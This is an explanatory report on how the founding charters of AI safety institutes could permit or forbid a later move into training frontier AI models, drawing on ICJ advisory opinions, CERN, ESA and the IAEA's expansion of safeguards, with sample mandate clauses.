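# How an AI safety institute's founding charter allows or rules out a later move into building AI models

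## AI safety institutes and what building models would add

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Its staff work mostly on models that private companies have trained. They try to find out, often before a model's release, whether it could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and how well its safeguards work. They report their findings to the developer and the government, and sometimes to the public. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) quotes a description that a group of governments agreed on in Seoul in 2024, which says such institutes do "AI safety research, testing, and/or developing guidance". The description does not mention training frontier models, which are models about as capable as the best that exist at the time, though "research"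 could be read to include it.

Britain set up the first AI safety institute in November 2023. It is now called the AI Security Institute and is part of the science ministry, DSIT. The institute reports £66 million in annual funding, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. DSIT says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. The institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, so this testing depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how fragile that cooperation can be. In September 2026, according to press reports, the White House asked the leading American labs to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

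The British government mainly gets information for the money it spends on its AI safety institute. On 29 November 2026, the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete unaided. That length had been doubling every eight months, but by February it was doubling in less than five. The next day, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*).

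The American counterpart is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, and has had three names in about three years. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the current name ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI) and lists the centre's tasks. These include signing voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, assessing foreign adversaries' AI systems, and defending American technology against foreign regulation. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, the centre runs on $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports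 that a House committee has advanced a bill to write the centre into law.

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI safety institute that would assess AI risks and encourage exchange with other states, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The institute formally launched on 31 August. For now it is a "virtual" institution that borrows staff from the federal cybersecurity office and the federal network regulator. Pralle and colleagues report agreement that it should not regulate anyone, but they describe its permanent legal form and the scope of its mandate as open. Germany is therefore still writing the kind of founding text that can allow or prevent a later move into building models.

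The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The AI Security Institute (2026) lists its ten members as Britain, France, the European Union, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. Germany plans to join. The network took its new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* links the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The members compare methods for evaluating models, but their aims differ. NIST (2026) promised that the American centre would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

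### Proposals for a joint laboratory

The network lets its members exchange information. The idea of a shared laboratory is older than any of the institutes. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, recommended that the United States and its allies set up a Multilateral AI Research Institute, or MAIRI. In May 2022 *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford, developed the recommendation into a detailed plan.

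Zhang and colleagues wanted member governments to fund and govern the institute jointly, under a founding agreement that would set its governance, values, research agenda and research security rules. The institute would have its own laboratory at an American university, with the US National Science Foundation as its main sponsor. Safety was only part of the purpose. The laboratory would do basic and applied AI research across many fields, partly to show that technology with democratic values at its core could be as powerful and profitable as technology without them. Building AI systems would therefore have been ordinary work there, but on a modest scale. Zhang and colleagues cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose largest machine cost an estimated $4.75 billion, as an example of spending beyond what they had in mind.

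A year later, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed something closer to a joint safety institute. The paper, by eleven authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, outlined four possible international bodies. One of them, the AI Safety Project, would bring leading researchers together to make advanced AI more reliable and harder to misuse. It was modelled on CERN and ITER, the international fusion reactor project. It would have its own engineers, a great deal of compute (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models), and access to advanced models through agreements with the companies that made them. Risk-conscious governments such as the American and British ones would probably start it with AI companies and civil society groups, and membership would broaden later.

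Ho and colleagues saw two main difficulties. The Project might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can watch the systems being built and catch mistakes early, though joint appointments could reduce this problem. The harder problem was giving researchers access to the companies' models. A visiting researcher could copy a model's weights (the numbers produced by training, with which anyone with enough compute can run the model), collect its answers to imitate it, or learn enough about its design to rebuild it. Companies might refuse to take that risk. Ho and colleagues suggested restricting membership and strictly compartmentalizing information, and they left open whether the Project would be the best way to do safety research.

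They assigned model building to a different body, the Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would acquire or develop advanced systems and spread access to them. When they considered combining the two bodies, they mostly discussed adding safety research to a Collaborative that already built models, which they thought could be done easily. They only briefly mentioned that a safety laboratory might start building models, suggesting that MAIRI and a planned British "Foundation Model Taskforce" might grow into joint efforts at safety research, "or potentially even develop frontier AI systems".

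The Taskforce became the British institute, a national body that tests other people's models. No government appears to have founded MAIRI or the AI Safety Project. As of December 2026, there are only national institutes linked by a network, and the joint institute remains a proposal. Nobody has yet signed its charter, which is an advantage for anyone who wants to design it well.

### Four steps from testing to operating a model

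An institute that moved from testing AI models to building them would probably do so gradually. The table lists four steps and roughly what each requires.

| Step | Money | Compute | Staff | Secrecy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Testing models that others have trained | Around $10 million a year at the low end | Enough to run models at length | Evaluators; specialists in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry | Developers' confidences, dangerous test results |
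| 2. Research with small training runs | Tens of millions a year | A share of a public supercomputer | Machine-learning researchers | Little for public models, much for borrowed ones |
| 3. Training a frontier-scale model for safety research | Billions | A very large data centre, for months | Engineers with experience of huge training runs | The institute's own weights and training methods |
| 4. Releasing or operating such a model | Billions, plus costs that grow with use | Further capacity to serve users | Operations, misuse monitoring, user support | The same weights, with outsiders now querying the model |

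"Development" means step 3 and everything above it, whatever the purpose. An institute that trains a frontier model is a developer even if it does so only for safety research and never releases the model. Slightly retraining someone else's finished model, for example to test how easily its safeguards can be removed, does not count as development, because the institute is studying a model that already exists.

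Testing is the cheapest activity, but good testing is becoming more expensive. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the British institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A test on a small compute budget can miss abilities that a larger one would reveal, so an institute with little money may judge a model to be weaker than it is. Testers often don't need a copy of the model's weights, however. Ho and colleagues note that researchers can design evaluations and attack a model's safeguards through an API, which lets outsiders send queries to a model without holding a copy of it.

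Small training runs bring an institute closer to building models and need far fewer resources than a company has. The AI Security Institute says its research covers safeguards, alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intend) and control, and such experiments often involve training or retraining small models. For scale, the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* describes awards to start-ups of up to one million GPU hours on a British public supercomputer, equivalent to running 1,000 AI chips for six weeks. A separate Sovereign AI Unit, which the science ministry created in November 2025, funds those start-ups. Britain therefore already pays for AI building, but has so far put that work outside its safety institute.

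Some research does need access to a model's weights, most obviously interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings to learn how it arrives at its answers. But Ho and colleagues point out that interpretability may not need the newest models, and anyone can download the weights of an open model. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. On that measure at least, an institute can study a model quite near the frontier without training one. This weakens the case for step 3, but only as long as companies keep releasing strong open models.

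Training a frontier model would be a much larger undertaking than an institute's present work. As an indication of the cost, Ho and colleagues cited news coverage of a four-year, $5 billion plan made in 2023 by the AI company Anthropic. The British institute's whole budget over four years comes to £264 million, roughly a fifteenth of that. Without a very large gift of compute, no institute of the present kind could move into development on its ordinary budget, so someone would have to approve extra money. Staffing would also be a problem. Cavanaugh and Camilleri already warn the British institute against overstretching its technical staff, and the additions they discuss are far smaller than a training programme.

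When an institute only tests models, the developer decides how much it sees. An institute with its own frontier model would have to keep the secrets itself, protecting the weights and the training methods from thieves and perhaps from some of its own member states. In return, its researchers could follow a model through training from the beginning and change the process to see what happens, which testing alone doesn't allow. Neither a company nor a foreign government could cut off their access, as happened to the British for those 17 days.

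Releasing a model would give the public access to it. Ho and colleagues doubt that anyone can easily stop outsiders from imitating a widely available model, or fully secure the systems that serve it against theft of the weights. They think a body that aims to spread the benefits of AI would need to pay for education and infrastructure in poorer countries, since access alone would not do much. An institute that operated a model would also be offering the same kind of product that it tests.

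The boundary between steps 2 and 3 moves over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates, partly from work on image recognition, that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching the performance of a 2022 frontier model would take a hundredth of the compute in 2026 and count as small-scale research. A charter that set this boundary at a fixed amount of compute or money would soon forbid, or allow, the wrong things.

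### Charters and the provisions that matter

A charter is a body's founding text, which may be a treaty, a statute, a company's articles of association or a minister's decision. A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. After signing a treaty, a state usually has to ratify it before being bound, which means giving formal consent, in most countries after a vote in parliament. Important amendments may also need ratification. Legal personality is a body's capacity to own property, sign contracts or treaties and be sued in its own name. An institute without it cannot own a data centre or a model's weights, so another body, such as a ministry or a university, has to own them on its behalf.

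Five parts of the founding arrangements do most to decide whether an institute can later move into development:

- the mandate clause, which states the institute's purposes and functions and anything it may not do;
- the amendment procedure, which determines who must agree before the charter changes;
- the legal form, which affects, among other things, whether some members can start a project without the rest;
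- the ownership of computers and models;
- the security-clearance rules, which decide who may see classified information and so who could work on a secret model.

Founders disagree about how a charter should treat a later move into building models because they fear different mistakes. Some expect that companies will stop sharing their models, or that safety research will need a frontier model nobody will lend, and they do not want to negotiate a new organisation in the middle of a crisis. Others think that companies will not share confidential information with a tester that might become a competitor, and that a laboratory shared between states is a risky place to keep a dangerous technology.

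## How purpose and function clauses set an organisation's limits

No charter can list everything an organisation will later want to do. Suppose several states found a joint AI safety institute whose charter covers testing and research but doesn't mention training frontier models. Some years later, the director proposes to train one. International lawyers have a fairly settled way of deciding whether the charter allows this, which starts from the principle of speciality. Under this principle, an international organisation has only the powers its founders gave it to serve their common interests, whereas a state can act in any field.

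To decide whether those powers include a particular activity, lawyers look at five things:

1. The stated purpose. The activity has to serve it.
2. The listed functions. If one of them covers the activity, on an ordinary reading of the words in their context, the organisation may go ahead unless the charter forbids it somewhere else.
3. Implied powers. These are powers that a charter does not list but that the body needs in order to carry out its stated functions.
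4. Express prohibitions. An organisation may use its functions to the full, but only as far as its charter does not restrict them. An implied power can't get round a clear ban.
5. Later practice. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, what the members have done since the founding counts if it establishes that they agree on what the charter means.

Implied powers and later practice cause most of the difficulty, because the founders' own words help least there. The leading cases are advisory opinions, in which the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, answers legal questions from UN bodies. These opinions do not bind states as judgments do, but international lawyers give them great weight.

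### Three opinions on unlisted powers

In 1948 attackers killed several people working for the UN, including Folke Bernadotte, its mediator in Palestine. The UN Charter did not mention a power to claim compensation from a state responsible for such an injury, so the General Assembly asked the ICJ whether the UN could itself do so. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the court held unanimously that the UN could claim for its own losses and, by eleven votes to four, that it could also claim for the victim's.

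The judges reasoned from the UN's tasks. Its members had given it organs and jobs of its own, and it could not do those jobs if every claim needed joint action by 58 or more foreign ministries. It also had to send agents to dangerous places. An agent who relied on a home government for protection might lose some independence from that government, and some agents had no home government. So the UN had, by "necessary implication", the power to bring claims itself, because that power was essential to its duties. The judges did not read "essential" very strictly. Without this power, the UN could still have sent people out, but they would have had less protection and might have worked less independently.

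The ICJ interpreted the UN's powers even more broadly in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962). UN members disagreed about who had to pay for the forces it had sent to the Middle East in 1956 and the Congo in 1960. Under the Charter, members share the "expenses of the Organization". Some states argued that the forces' costs were not such expenses, because peace and security were the Security Council's responsibility and the General Assembly could only make recommendations. The ICJ rejected this argument by nine votes to five.

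The judges tested the spending against the UN's purposes, the first of which is international peace and security. They held that if an action can fairly be called appropriate for fulfilling a stated purpose, the organisation is presumed to have had the power to take it. This test is easier to satisfy than the 1949 one, because the action only has to be "appropriate" rather than "essential", and an objector has to overcome a presumption. The judges also relied on practice. The General Assembly had voted money for the Middle East force year after year, and the Security Council had repeatedly backed the Congo operation without a dissenting vote. The judges accepted that only the Security Council could order coercive action against a state, but the Middle East force had gone in with Egypt's consent, so it did not breach that limit.

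The 1962 opinion also concluded that each UN organ has to judge its own powers, at least initially, because the UN's founders had turned down proposals in 1945 to make the court the final interpreter of the Charter.

The World Health Organization (WHO) had much less success at the ICJ. In 1993 its assembly of member states asked the court whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would be breaking international law, given the effects on health and the environment. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the court declined, by eleven votes to three, to answer because the question lay outside the WHO's work.

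The WHO's constitution lists 22 functions, and the judges accepted that these let it deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and prepare for them. But a bomb would injure people in the same way whether or not its use was legal, so legality did not change what the WHO had to do. The assembly replied that no health service could cope with a nuclear war, so the only real protection was to prevent one, and prevention required clarity about the law. The judges answered that the WHO could take only preventive measures within its listed functions, and that questions of force and disarmament belonged to the UN itself. They thought the idea of a specialised agency would mean very little if an agency could take up any subject that affected its goals.

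The WHO's practice didn't support its case either. Its earlier resolutions had dealt with the health effects of nuclear weapons, never their legality. The 1993 resolution had passed despite opposition, so it could not on its own show that the members agreed on a new reading of their constitution. The assembly had followed its voting rules, but the judges treated that as a separate matter, because a proper majority cannot give an organisation a power that its charter withholds.

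The first two opinions widened an organisation's powers and the third narrowed them, partly because the UN has very broad purposes and the WHO has one field. The opinions also differ in how the new power related to existing work, which is more useful for judging an AI safety institute. Being able to claim compensation helped the UN run its existing missions, whereas knowing the legal status of nuclear weapons would not have changed the WHO's medical work. Training its own frontier model would let an institute do safety experiments it could not otherwise do, which puts it closer to the UN of 1949. But the institute would also be a specialised body like the WHO, and if its founders had given the job of building models to another organisation, the 1996 reasoning would count heavily against the institute building them.

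A joint institute outside the UN system could not put the question to the ICJ, since only bodies authorised under the UN Charter can request advisory opinions. Unless its charter named a court or an arbitrator, the governing board would decide what the institute's powers were. The question hardly arises in this form for the existing British institute, because it is part of a ministry and ministers can give it new work within domestic law and the budget that Parliament votes.

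### Four ways to draft the mandate

Founders can make these arguments easier or harder to win by how they word the mandate clause. Four patterns are common, and most charters mix them.

| Pattern | Example | Effect on a later move into development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed list | CERN's convention: the organisation shall "confine its activities to the following" | Development needs an amendment unless it is a means of doing something on the list |
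| Broad purpose | WHO constitution: "the highest possible level of health" | Supporters have to show that development serves the purpose, which is easier the broader the purpose is |
| Catch-all for further functions | EU treaty, Article 352: the Council "shall adopt the appropriate measures" | Members can approve development under the existing charter, by whatever vote the clause requires |
| Prohibition | CERN's convention: "no concern with work for military requirements" | Supporters have to amend the charter or argue that the ban does not apply |

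A closed list of functions limits what an organisation works on, but usually not the methods it uses. CERN's list, for example, covers laboratories and cooperation in particle physics. It doesn't include software for the general public, yet the World Wide Web began at CERN in 1989 as a way for physicists to share information. Similarly, an institute with "research" on a closed list could argue that training a model is only a research method.

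Catch-all clauses vary a great deal. The last of the WHO's 22 functions is to take "all necessary action" to attain its objective. The assembly cited this clause in 1993, but it made no difference. Because such a clause only authorises action towards the objective, it adds little to what the organisation could already do under its implied powers.

The EU's clause is much stronger. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *A Theory of International Organization*, give it as an example of founders explicitly letting an organisation take up problems they had not foreseen. It applies when the EU needs to act to reach one of its objectives but the treaties have not provided the powers. The Commission must propose the action, the European Parliament must consent, and the Council of member governments must agree unanimously. A state that dislikes the new activity can therefore block it by voting against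 it, without having to win an argument about wording. The OEEC, which ran the Marshall Plan in Europe, also had a catch-all clause, which its members later used.

An AI safety institute's charter could include a clause like the EU's, allowing its council to add functions "related to the safety of advanced AI" by unanimous vote. This would suit founders who expect the institute to need a frontier model but can't yet agree on building one. Founders who want to rule out development should omit the clause or state that it cannot override the charter's prohibitions.

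### How two prohibitions have held up

CERN's founders signed its convention in 1953, when most people closely associated nuclear physics with nuclear weapons. The convention bans military work and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. A secret weapons project would break both rules, but neither rule stops others, including weapons laboratories, from using the physics CERN publishes.

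The ban has lasted more than seventy years, but it has not had a hard test. Britain and France, the two founding members that built nuclear weapons, did so in their own laboratories and did not need CERN. CERN therefore shows that a clear prohibition can last when no powerful member wants to break it, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if several did.

The European Space Agency's (ESA) 1975 convention commits it to promote European cooperation in space "for exclusively peaceful purposes". "Peaceful" can mean "non-military", which would rule out all defence work, or "non-aggressive", which would allow a satellite that helps an army defend its own country. According to Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new ‘non-aggressive’ space security initiative* (2025), the agency presented itself as purely civil for its first fifty years and disavowed any connection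 with defence. Governments then became more worried about Russian threats to their satellites and about depending on the United States.

In November 2025, ESA's members approved €1.35 billion over three years for a programme called European Resilience from Space, about 6% of a record €22.3 billion budget. The money will initially go towards sharing frequent, detailed satellite images between countries, supported by new navigation services and secure communications. ESA (2025) announced a "clear mandate" for "non-aggressive defence purposes" and called it a historic change. ESA's council had prepared for this in June by passing a resolution that allowed the work to go ahead as an optional programme, which only the members who choose to join pay for and direct. After the November vote, states had until the following year to add money.

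The agency's announcement lists two resolutions from the meeting, one on Europe's future in space and one on the budget for ESA's mandatory activities. It does not mention an amendment to the convention. ESA's members seem to have moved into defence by reading "peaceful" as "non-aggressive", without changing the text.

There is a reasonable legal case for what they did. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *The European Space Context after ESA's 2025 Ministerial Council Meeting* points out that most space activities have both civilian and defence uses, and that space and security have been linked from the outset. A satellite that photographs floods, for example, can also photograph tanks. On the other side, the founders wrote "exclusively", and the organisation then stayed away from defence for fifty years, which is the sort of practice lawyers use to establish what a treaty means. But if all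 23 members accept the new reading, their new practice is also evidence of what the treaty means, and the only states entitled to object will already have agreed to the change.

The wording probably helped, because "peaceful" describes an aim, and people can often redescribe their work to fit an approved aim. CERN's phrase also refers to a purpose, but "military" covers defence as well as attack, so redescribing the work as defence would not help there. A charter that let an AI institute train frontier models "only for safety purposes" would have a worse version of ESA's problem, because some companies that build frontier models already say they do so for the sake of safety. Founders who want to rule out training should name it in the charter and make clear that a good motive does not exempt it.

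### Whether open-ended charters lead to wider work

Hooghe and colleagues have the best statistics on how often wording matters, which two cases can't show. Their data cover 76 international organisations year by year from 1950 to 2010. They used a word list to classify each organisation's founding documents as "general purpose" or "task-specific". General purpose organisations have open-ended aims, such as the EU's "ever closer union", while task-specific ones have a defined problem to work on. CERN and ESA both have task-specific founding texts. The researchers then used eight legal, financial and organisational indicators to count how many of 25 policy areas each organisation handled each year.

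From their founding to 2010, general purpose organisations added an average of 6.2 policy areas, while task-specific ones added about one. The yearly averages were 0.185 and 0.022, or roughly one new area every five years compared with one every 45. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The wording may not have caused the difference. Hooghe and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to treat the contract as the cause and the portfolio as the effect, because states have in mind the kind of organisation they want and write the founding document to match. General purpose organisations also tend to be small groups of similar countries, with a median of ten members, compared with 110 for task-specific ones. Governments that trust one another may both write looser charters and find it easier to add new tasks later.

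Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) tried to separate the two explanations in *Online appendix for "A Theory of International Organization"*. Their regressions include the type of contract and a measure of "community", meaning how similar the members are in religion, culture, geography, political system and legal tradition. In their main models both predicted wider portfolios, even after controls for wealth, democracy and several other factors. They also ran a model designed for whole-number counts, such as the number of policy areas. In that model, the type of contract was statistically significant until they added community, which halved the coefficient for contract type from 0.008 to 0.004 and left it no longer significant. The wording may therefore have an independent effect, but the evidence for it depends on the choice of model.

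The study's numbers are also hard to apply to an AI safety institute because they count broad policy areas. An institute that went from testing models to training them would probably stay within the same area, research, so the data would not show it as having expanded. The study finds that organisations with specific charters tend not to move into new fields, but it leaves open whether they also tend not to take on bigger and riskier work in their original field.

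*Discovering cooperation* (Lenz, Ceka and colleagues, 2022), a later study by some of the same researchers, comes a little closer to that question. It examined how far member states delegated authority to the organisation's own bodies in 41 regional organisations from 1950 to 2019. It found that open-ended contracts let members discover new forms of cooperation over time, including closer collaboration in areas they already shared, and that this created demand for more delegation. In mostly democratic organisations, political controversy slowed this process and grew as the organisation took on more policy areas. A joint AI institute founded by democracies might therefore meet more domestic resistance as it expanded its work, even under a permissive charter.

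### A worked example: "research on the safety of advanced AI"

Suppose a joint institute's charter gives it one function, "research on the safety of advanced AI", with no catch-all clause and no prohibition. Does that function cover training a frontier model to study it?

The best argument that the clause permits training models rests on the word "research". The clause doesn't limit the methods the institute can use, and some experiments require control over the training itself. On this view, training is a way of performing the listed function, so the institute doesn't need an implied power. If it did need one, the 1949 opinion would support it. The UN could not do its work if it depended on dozens of foreign ministries, and an institute can't do independent research if a company can cut off its access to models, as happened to the British institute in 2026. Once the members had approved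 the funding, the institute could also invoke the 1962 presumption that an action appropriate to its purpose is within its powers.

The best opposing argument starts from the word "safety". The members founded the institute to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, and training a frontier model adds another potentially dangerous system to the world. It also isn't clearly necessary, since researchers can already learn a good deal from small, borrowed and open models. A frontier training run would still be useful, perhaps very useful, but lawyers won't imply a power just because it is useful.

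Opponents could add that the permissive argument would justify too much. If the institute may do whatever would improve its understanding of AI safety, it could open a chip factory because chips affect safety. The WHO's claim failed in 1996 for a similar reason. Cost is another objection, because states that agreed to spend tens of millions a year on research probably did not think they were authorising a project costing billions.

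On the text alone, the permissive reading seems somewhat better. Training a model to study it is research in the ordinary sense, and the WHO lost because it had moved to a new subject, whereas the institute would be using an expensive method to study its existing one. The chip factory comparison is weaker than it looks, since making chips is not itself research on AI safety. But the permissive reading would be an uncertain basis for spending billions. It gets weaker if the charter also describes the institute's work as testing models "submitted by developers", if another international body has the task of building models, or if some members have objected from the start. It also doesn't cover releasing the model, because serving a model to the public is a different activity from studying it. An institute might still argue that a small trial with outside users is part of the research.

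With a clause this vague, the answer would depend largely on who held the votes and the money when the question came up. Founders who want the institute to have the power could write:

> The Institute shall conduct research on the safety of advanced AI. For this purpose it may train AI models of any level of capability, including models that match the most capable in existence. It must have the Council's approval before giving the public access to a model it has trained.

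The words "of any level of capability" address the objection about scale. The last sentence makes release a separate decision, so that the institute does not release the model just because it is finished and people want to use it.

Founders who want to rule development out could write:

> The Institute shall conduct research on the safety of advanced AI. It shall not train a frontier model, or fund or take part in training one, for any purpose, including safety research. A frontier model is one that comes close to the most capable in existence on tests the Council chooses each year. This prohibition covers further training of an existing model if it produces a frontier model substantially more capable than the original.

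This version still allows small training runs. "Including safety research" rules out the reinterpretation that ESA's members used, and "pay for or take part in" stops the institute from hiring a company to do the training. Without the last sentence, an institute could download a strong open model, train it much further and claim that it had only modified someone else's work. That sentence still allows the slight retraining that testers do.

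The yearly choice of tests is the weak point, because the Council could loosen the ban without amending the charter by picking tests on which the institute's planned model would fall well short of the frontier. A fixed compute limit would prevent this, but such limits go out of date quickly. It might be better to require the Council to choose the tests unanimously, and to keep the previous year's tests if members can't agree. Because more models would score near the top of old tests over time, keeping them would tend to make the ban stricter, and members who wanted a looser ban would have to persuade everyone else.

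## How the International Atomic Energy Agency took on new functions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its charter, the Statute, took effect in July 1957. The agency has since taken on at least seven large new tasks, but its members, now about 180 countries, have never amended the article that lists its functions. According to the French edition of the Statute, the amendments in force all concern the article on the agency's governing board.

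Article III of the IAEA's Statute gave the agency broad functions from the start. It authorises the agency to encourage peaceful nuclear research and development and to "perform any operation or service useful in" that work. The agency may supply nuclear material and equipment, spread information, train scientists, set safety standards and acquire its own facilities. It may also run safeguards, the accounting checks and inspections that show whether nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use.

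The agency's 35-member Board of Governors decides most questions by simple majority, so a majority can usually start new work that the Statute covers. Inspections are harder to start because they also need the consent of the state concerned. Joining the agency does not oblige a state to accept safeguards (Rockwood, 2013, *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards*). A state normally consents by signing a separate agreement.

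| Expansion | Statute provision | Who decided | What states had to sign | Who paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First safeguards rules, 1961–68 | III.A.5 (safeguards) | Board | An agreement covering particular materials or facilities | All members, through the regular budget |
| Safeguards on whole countries, from 1971 | III.A.5 | Treaty negotiators, then the Board | The Non-Proliferation Treaty and an agreement with the agency | Regular budget, with poorer members shielded from most increases |
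| Safety work after Chernobyl, 1986 | III.A.6 (safety) | Board and General Conference | Two conventions for new duties; nothing for advice | Regular budget and donations |
| Additional Protocol, 1997 | III.A.5 | Board | A protocol, state by state | Mainly the regular budget |
| Nuclear security, from 2002 | No clause names it; general clauses on services and safety come closest | Board | Nothing, to receive help | Mostly donors |
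| Fuel bank, approved 2010 | III and IX (supply of materials) | Board | Agreements with the host and transit countries | Donors |
| Checking the Iran deal, from 2015 | III.A.5 | UN Security Council asked; Board authorised | Nothing for other members; Iran accepted extra checks | Mostly donors at first |

### From checking shipments to checking countries

The agency's founders expected it to act as an intermediary in the nuclear trade and inspect what passed through. The Board adopted its first safeguards rules in 1961, replaced them in 1965 and extended them twice by 1968 to cover more kinds of plant. The safeguards document reproduced in IAEA (2026) cites Article III.A.5 of the Statute as its authority. The document's main purpose was to let the agency meet its existing duty under the Statute to ensure, as far as it could, that its assistance did not serve a military purpose. A state that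 wanted supplies under safeguards signed an agreement that covered only those supplies, not the rest of its nuclear industry.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, greatly expanded the agency's safeguards work. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, including what they had produced themselves. The Statute needed no amendment because Article III.A.5 already allowed the agency to apply safeguards to any "bilateral or multilateral arrangement" when the parties asked. A committee open to all members drafted a model agreement, the Board approved it in 1971, and each state then had to sign its own version.

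After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the agency relied on Article III.A.6, which the IAEA describes as the basis for its safety work. Under the Statute, safety standards apply to the agency's own operations and to projects it assists, and elsewhere only if states ask. The agency could therefore expand its advice and power plant reviews by invitation, but a duty to warn other countries of an accident needed a treaty. Government experts drafted two conventions that summer, one on warnings and one on emergency help, and a special session of the General Conference adopted them in September. The conventions were adopted within five months of a disaster that nobody could dispute, which is very fast for a treaty.

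### How officials sorted the reforms of the 1990s

In 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while under full NPT safeguards. The programme had begun at Tuwaitha, a research centre where the agency was already safeguarding some material. The safeguards system, which a Swiss governor later called "basically a system for honest people", could check what Iraq had declared but was poor at finding what Iraq had left out.

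The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995) contains the staff papers and Board debates about what to do next. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the agency had to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. In December 1993 the staff launched Programme 93+2 to work out the technical, financial and legal sides of a set of reforms in about two years.

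The agency staff's first full report, in February 1995, set out two ways to read the model safeguards agreement. On the broad reading, the agency had a duty to verify that a country had no undeclared nuclear activities, so the agreement had to give it the means. This is close to the implied-powers argument that the UN won with in 1949. On the restrictive reading, every power had to appear in the text. The staff took a position in between, looking for powers that the agreement granted "explicitly or implicitly" based on its wording, its negotiating history and later practice. They admitted that some of the measures they wanted had no basis in the agreement.

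The Statute plainly allowed the agency to run safeguards, so the staff were interpreting the agreements that states had signed. The difficulty was working out how much each state had already agreed to accept.

Environmental sampling illustrates how the sorting worked. Every nuclear process sheds tiny traces of material, and a laboratory can often identify the process from a wipe of a nearby surface. The 1971 model agreement did not mention this technique, but it let inspectors use "other objective methods which have been demonstrated to be technically feasible". The agency ran sampling trials in eleven countries and argued that these demonstrated the technique's feasibility. It concluded that the clause let inspectors take samples anywhere they already had a right to be, though it gave them no access to new places.

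The staff stretched the text further on surprise inspections. The agreement allowed the agency to carry out some routine inspections without notice. Inspectors can't arrive without notice if they must first apply for a visa, so the staff inferred that states had to issue suitable visas in advance or waive them. But routine inspections covered only "strategic points", the places in a plant where inspectors could measure or monitor the material. The agency would need new consent to make surprise visits to a neighboring building.

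| Subject | Covered by existing authority | Needed new authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Work using nuclear material at declared locations | Work on the nuclear fuel cycle without nuclear material |
| Information about the industry | Past production records; early designs of new plants; a description of activities involving nuclear material | Uranium mines; makers of major nuclear equipment; long-term plans |
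| Places open to routine inspection | Strategic points | Other parts of the same sites, and related sites without nuclear material |
| Sampling | Wherever inspectors already had access | Places that opened under the new authority |
| Surprise inspections | Strategic points | Elsewhere on the sites |
| Communications | Satellite and other links already available in the country | Links not yet available there |

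In May 1995 the staff divided the reforms into Part 1, which they thought they could start under existing authority, and Part 2, which needed new authority. They did this to save time, but kept insisting that the two parts were one package.

When the Board met in June, several governors disputed how the staff had sorted the measures. Brazil's governor objected to the demand for old records. The model agreement required states to keep records for at least five years, and he thought its drafters would not have written that if they had meant to open decades of earlier files. India's governor argued that sampling needed each state's consent. Algeria's rejected the inference about visas, and Cuba's wanted to apply only measures that both the agency and the state concerned considered lawful. Greece's governor thought the staff had been too cautious and could shorten the list in Part 2. Hans Blix,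 the agency's director general, acknowledged that even his staff disagreed about how far their authority went.

The Board "took note" of the plan for Part 1 and urged states to cooperate, on the understanding that the staff would consult them individually. It did not formally adopt the legal analysis. The mild wording of "took note" probably helped, because a governor who doubted the basis for one measure could let the plan proceed without endorsing every argument for it.

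The voluntary trials may have helped too. Australia's governor observed that the countries worried about side effects were those that had not taken part in the trials. Countries that already liked the reforms were more likely to volunteer, however, which weakens this evidence. Still, the trials gave the Board experience to discuss. Inspectors had made 25 surprise visits with broad access in four countries, and had never waited more than two hours to get in.

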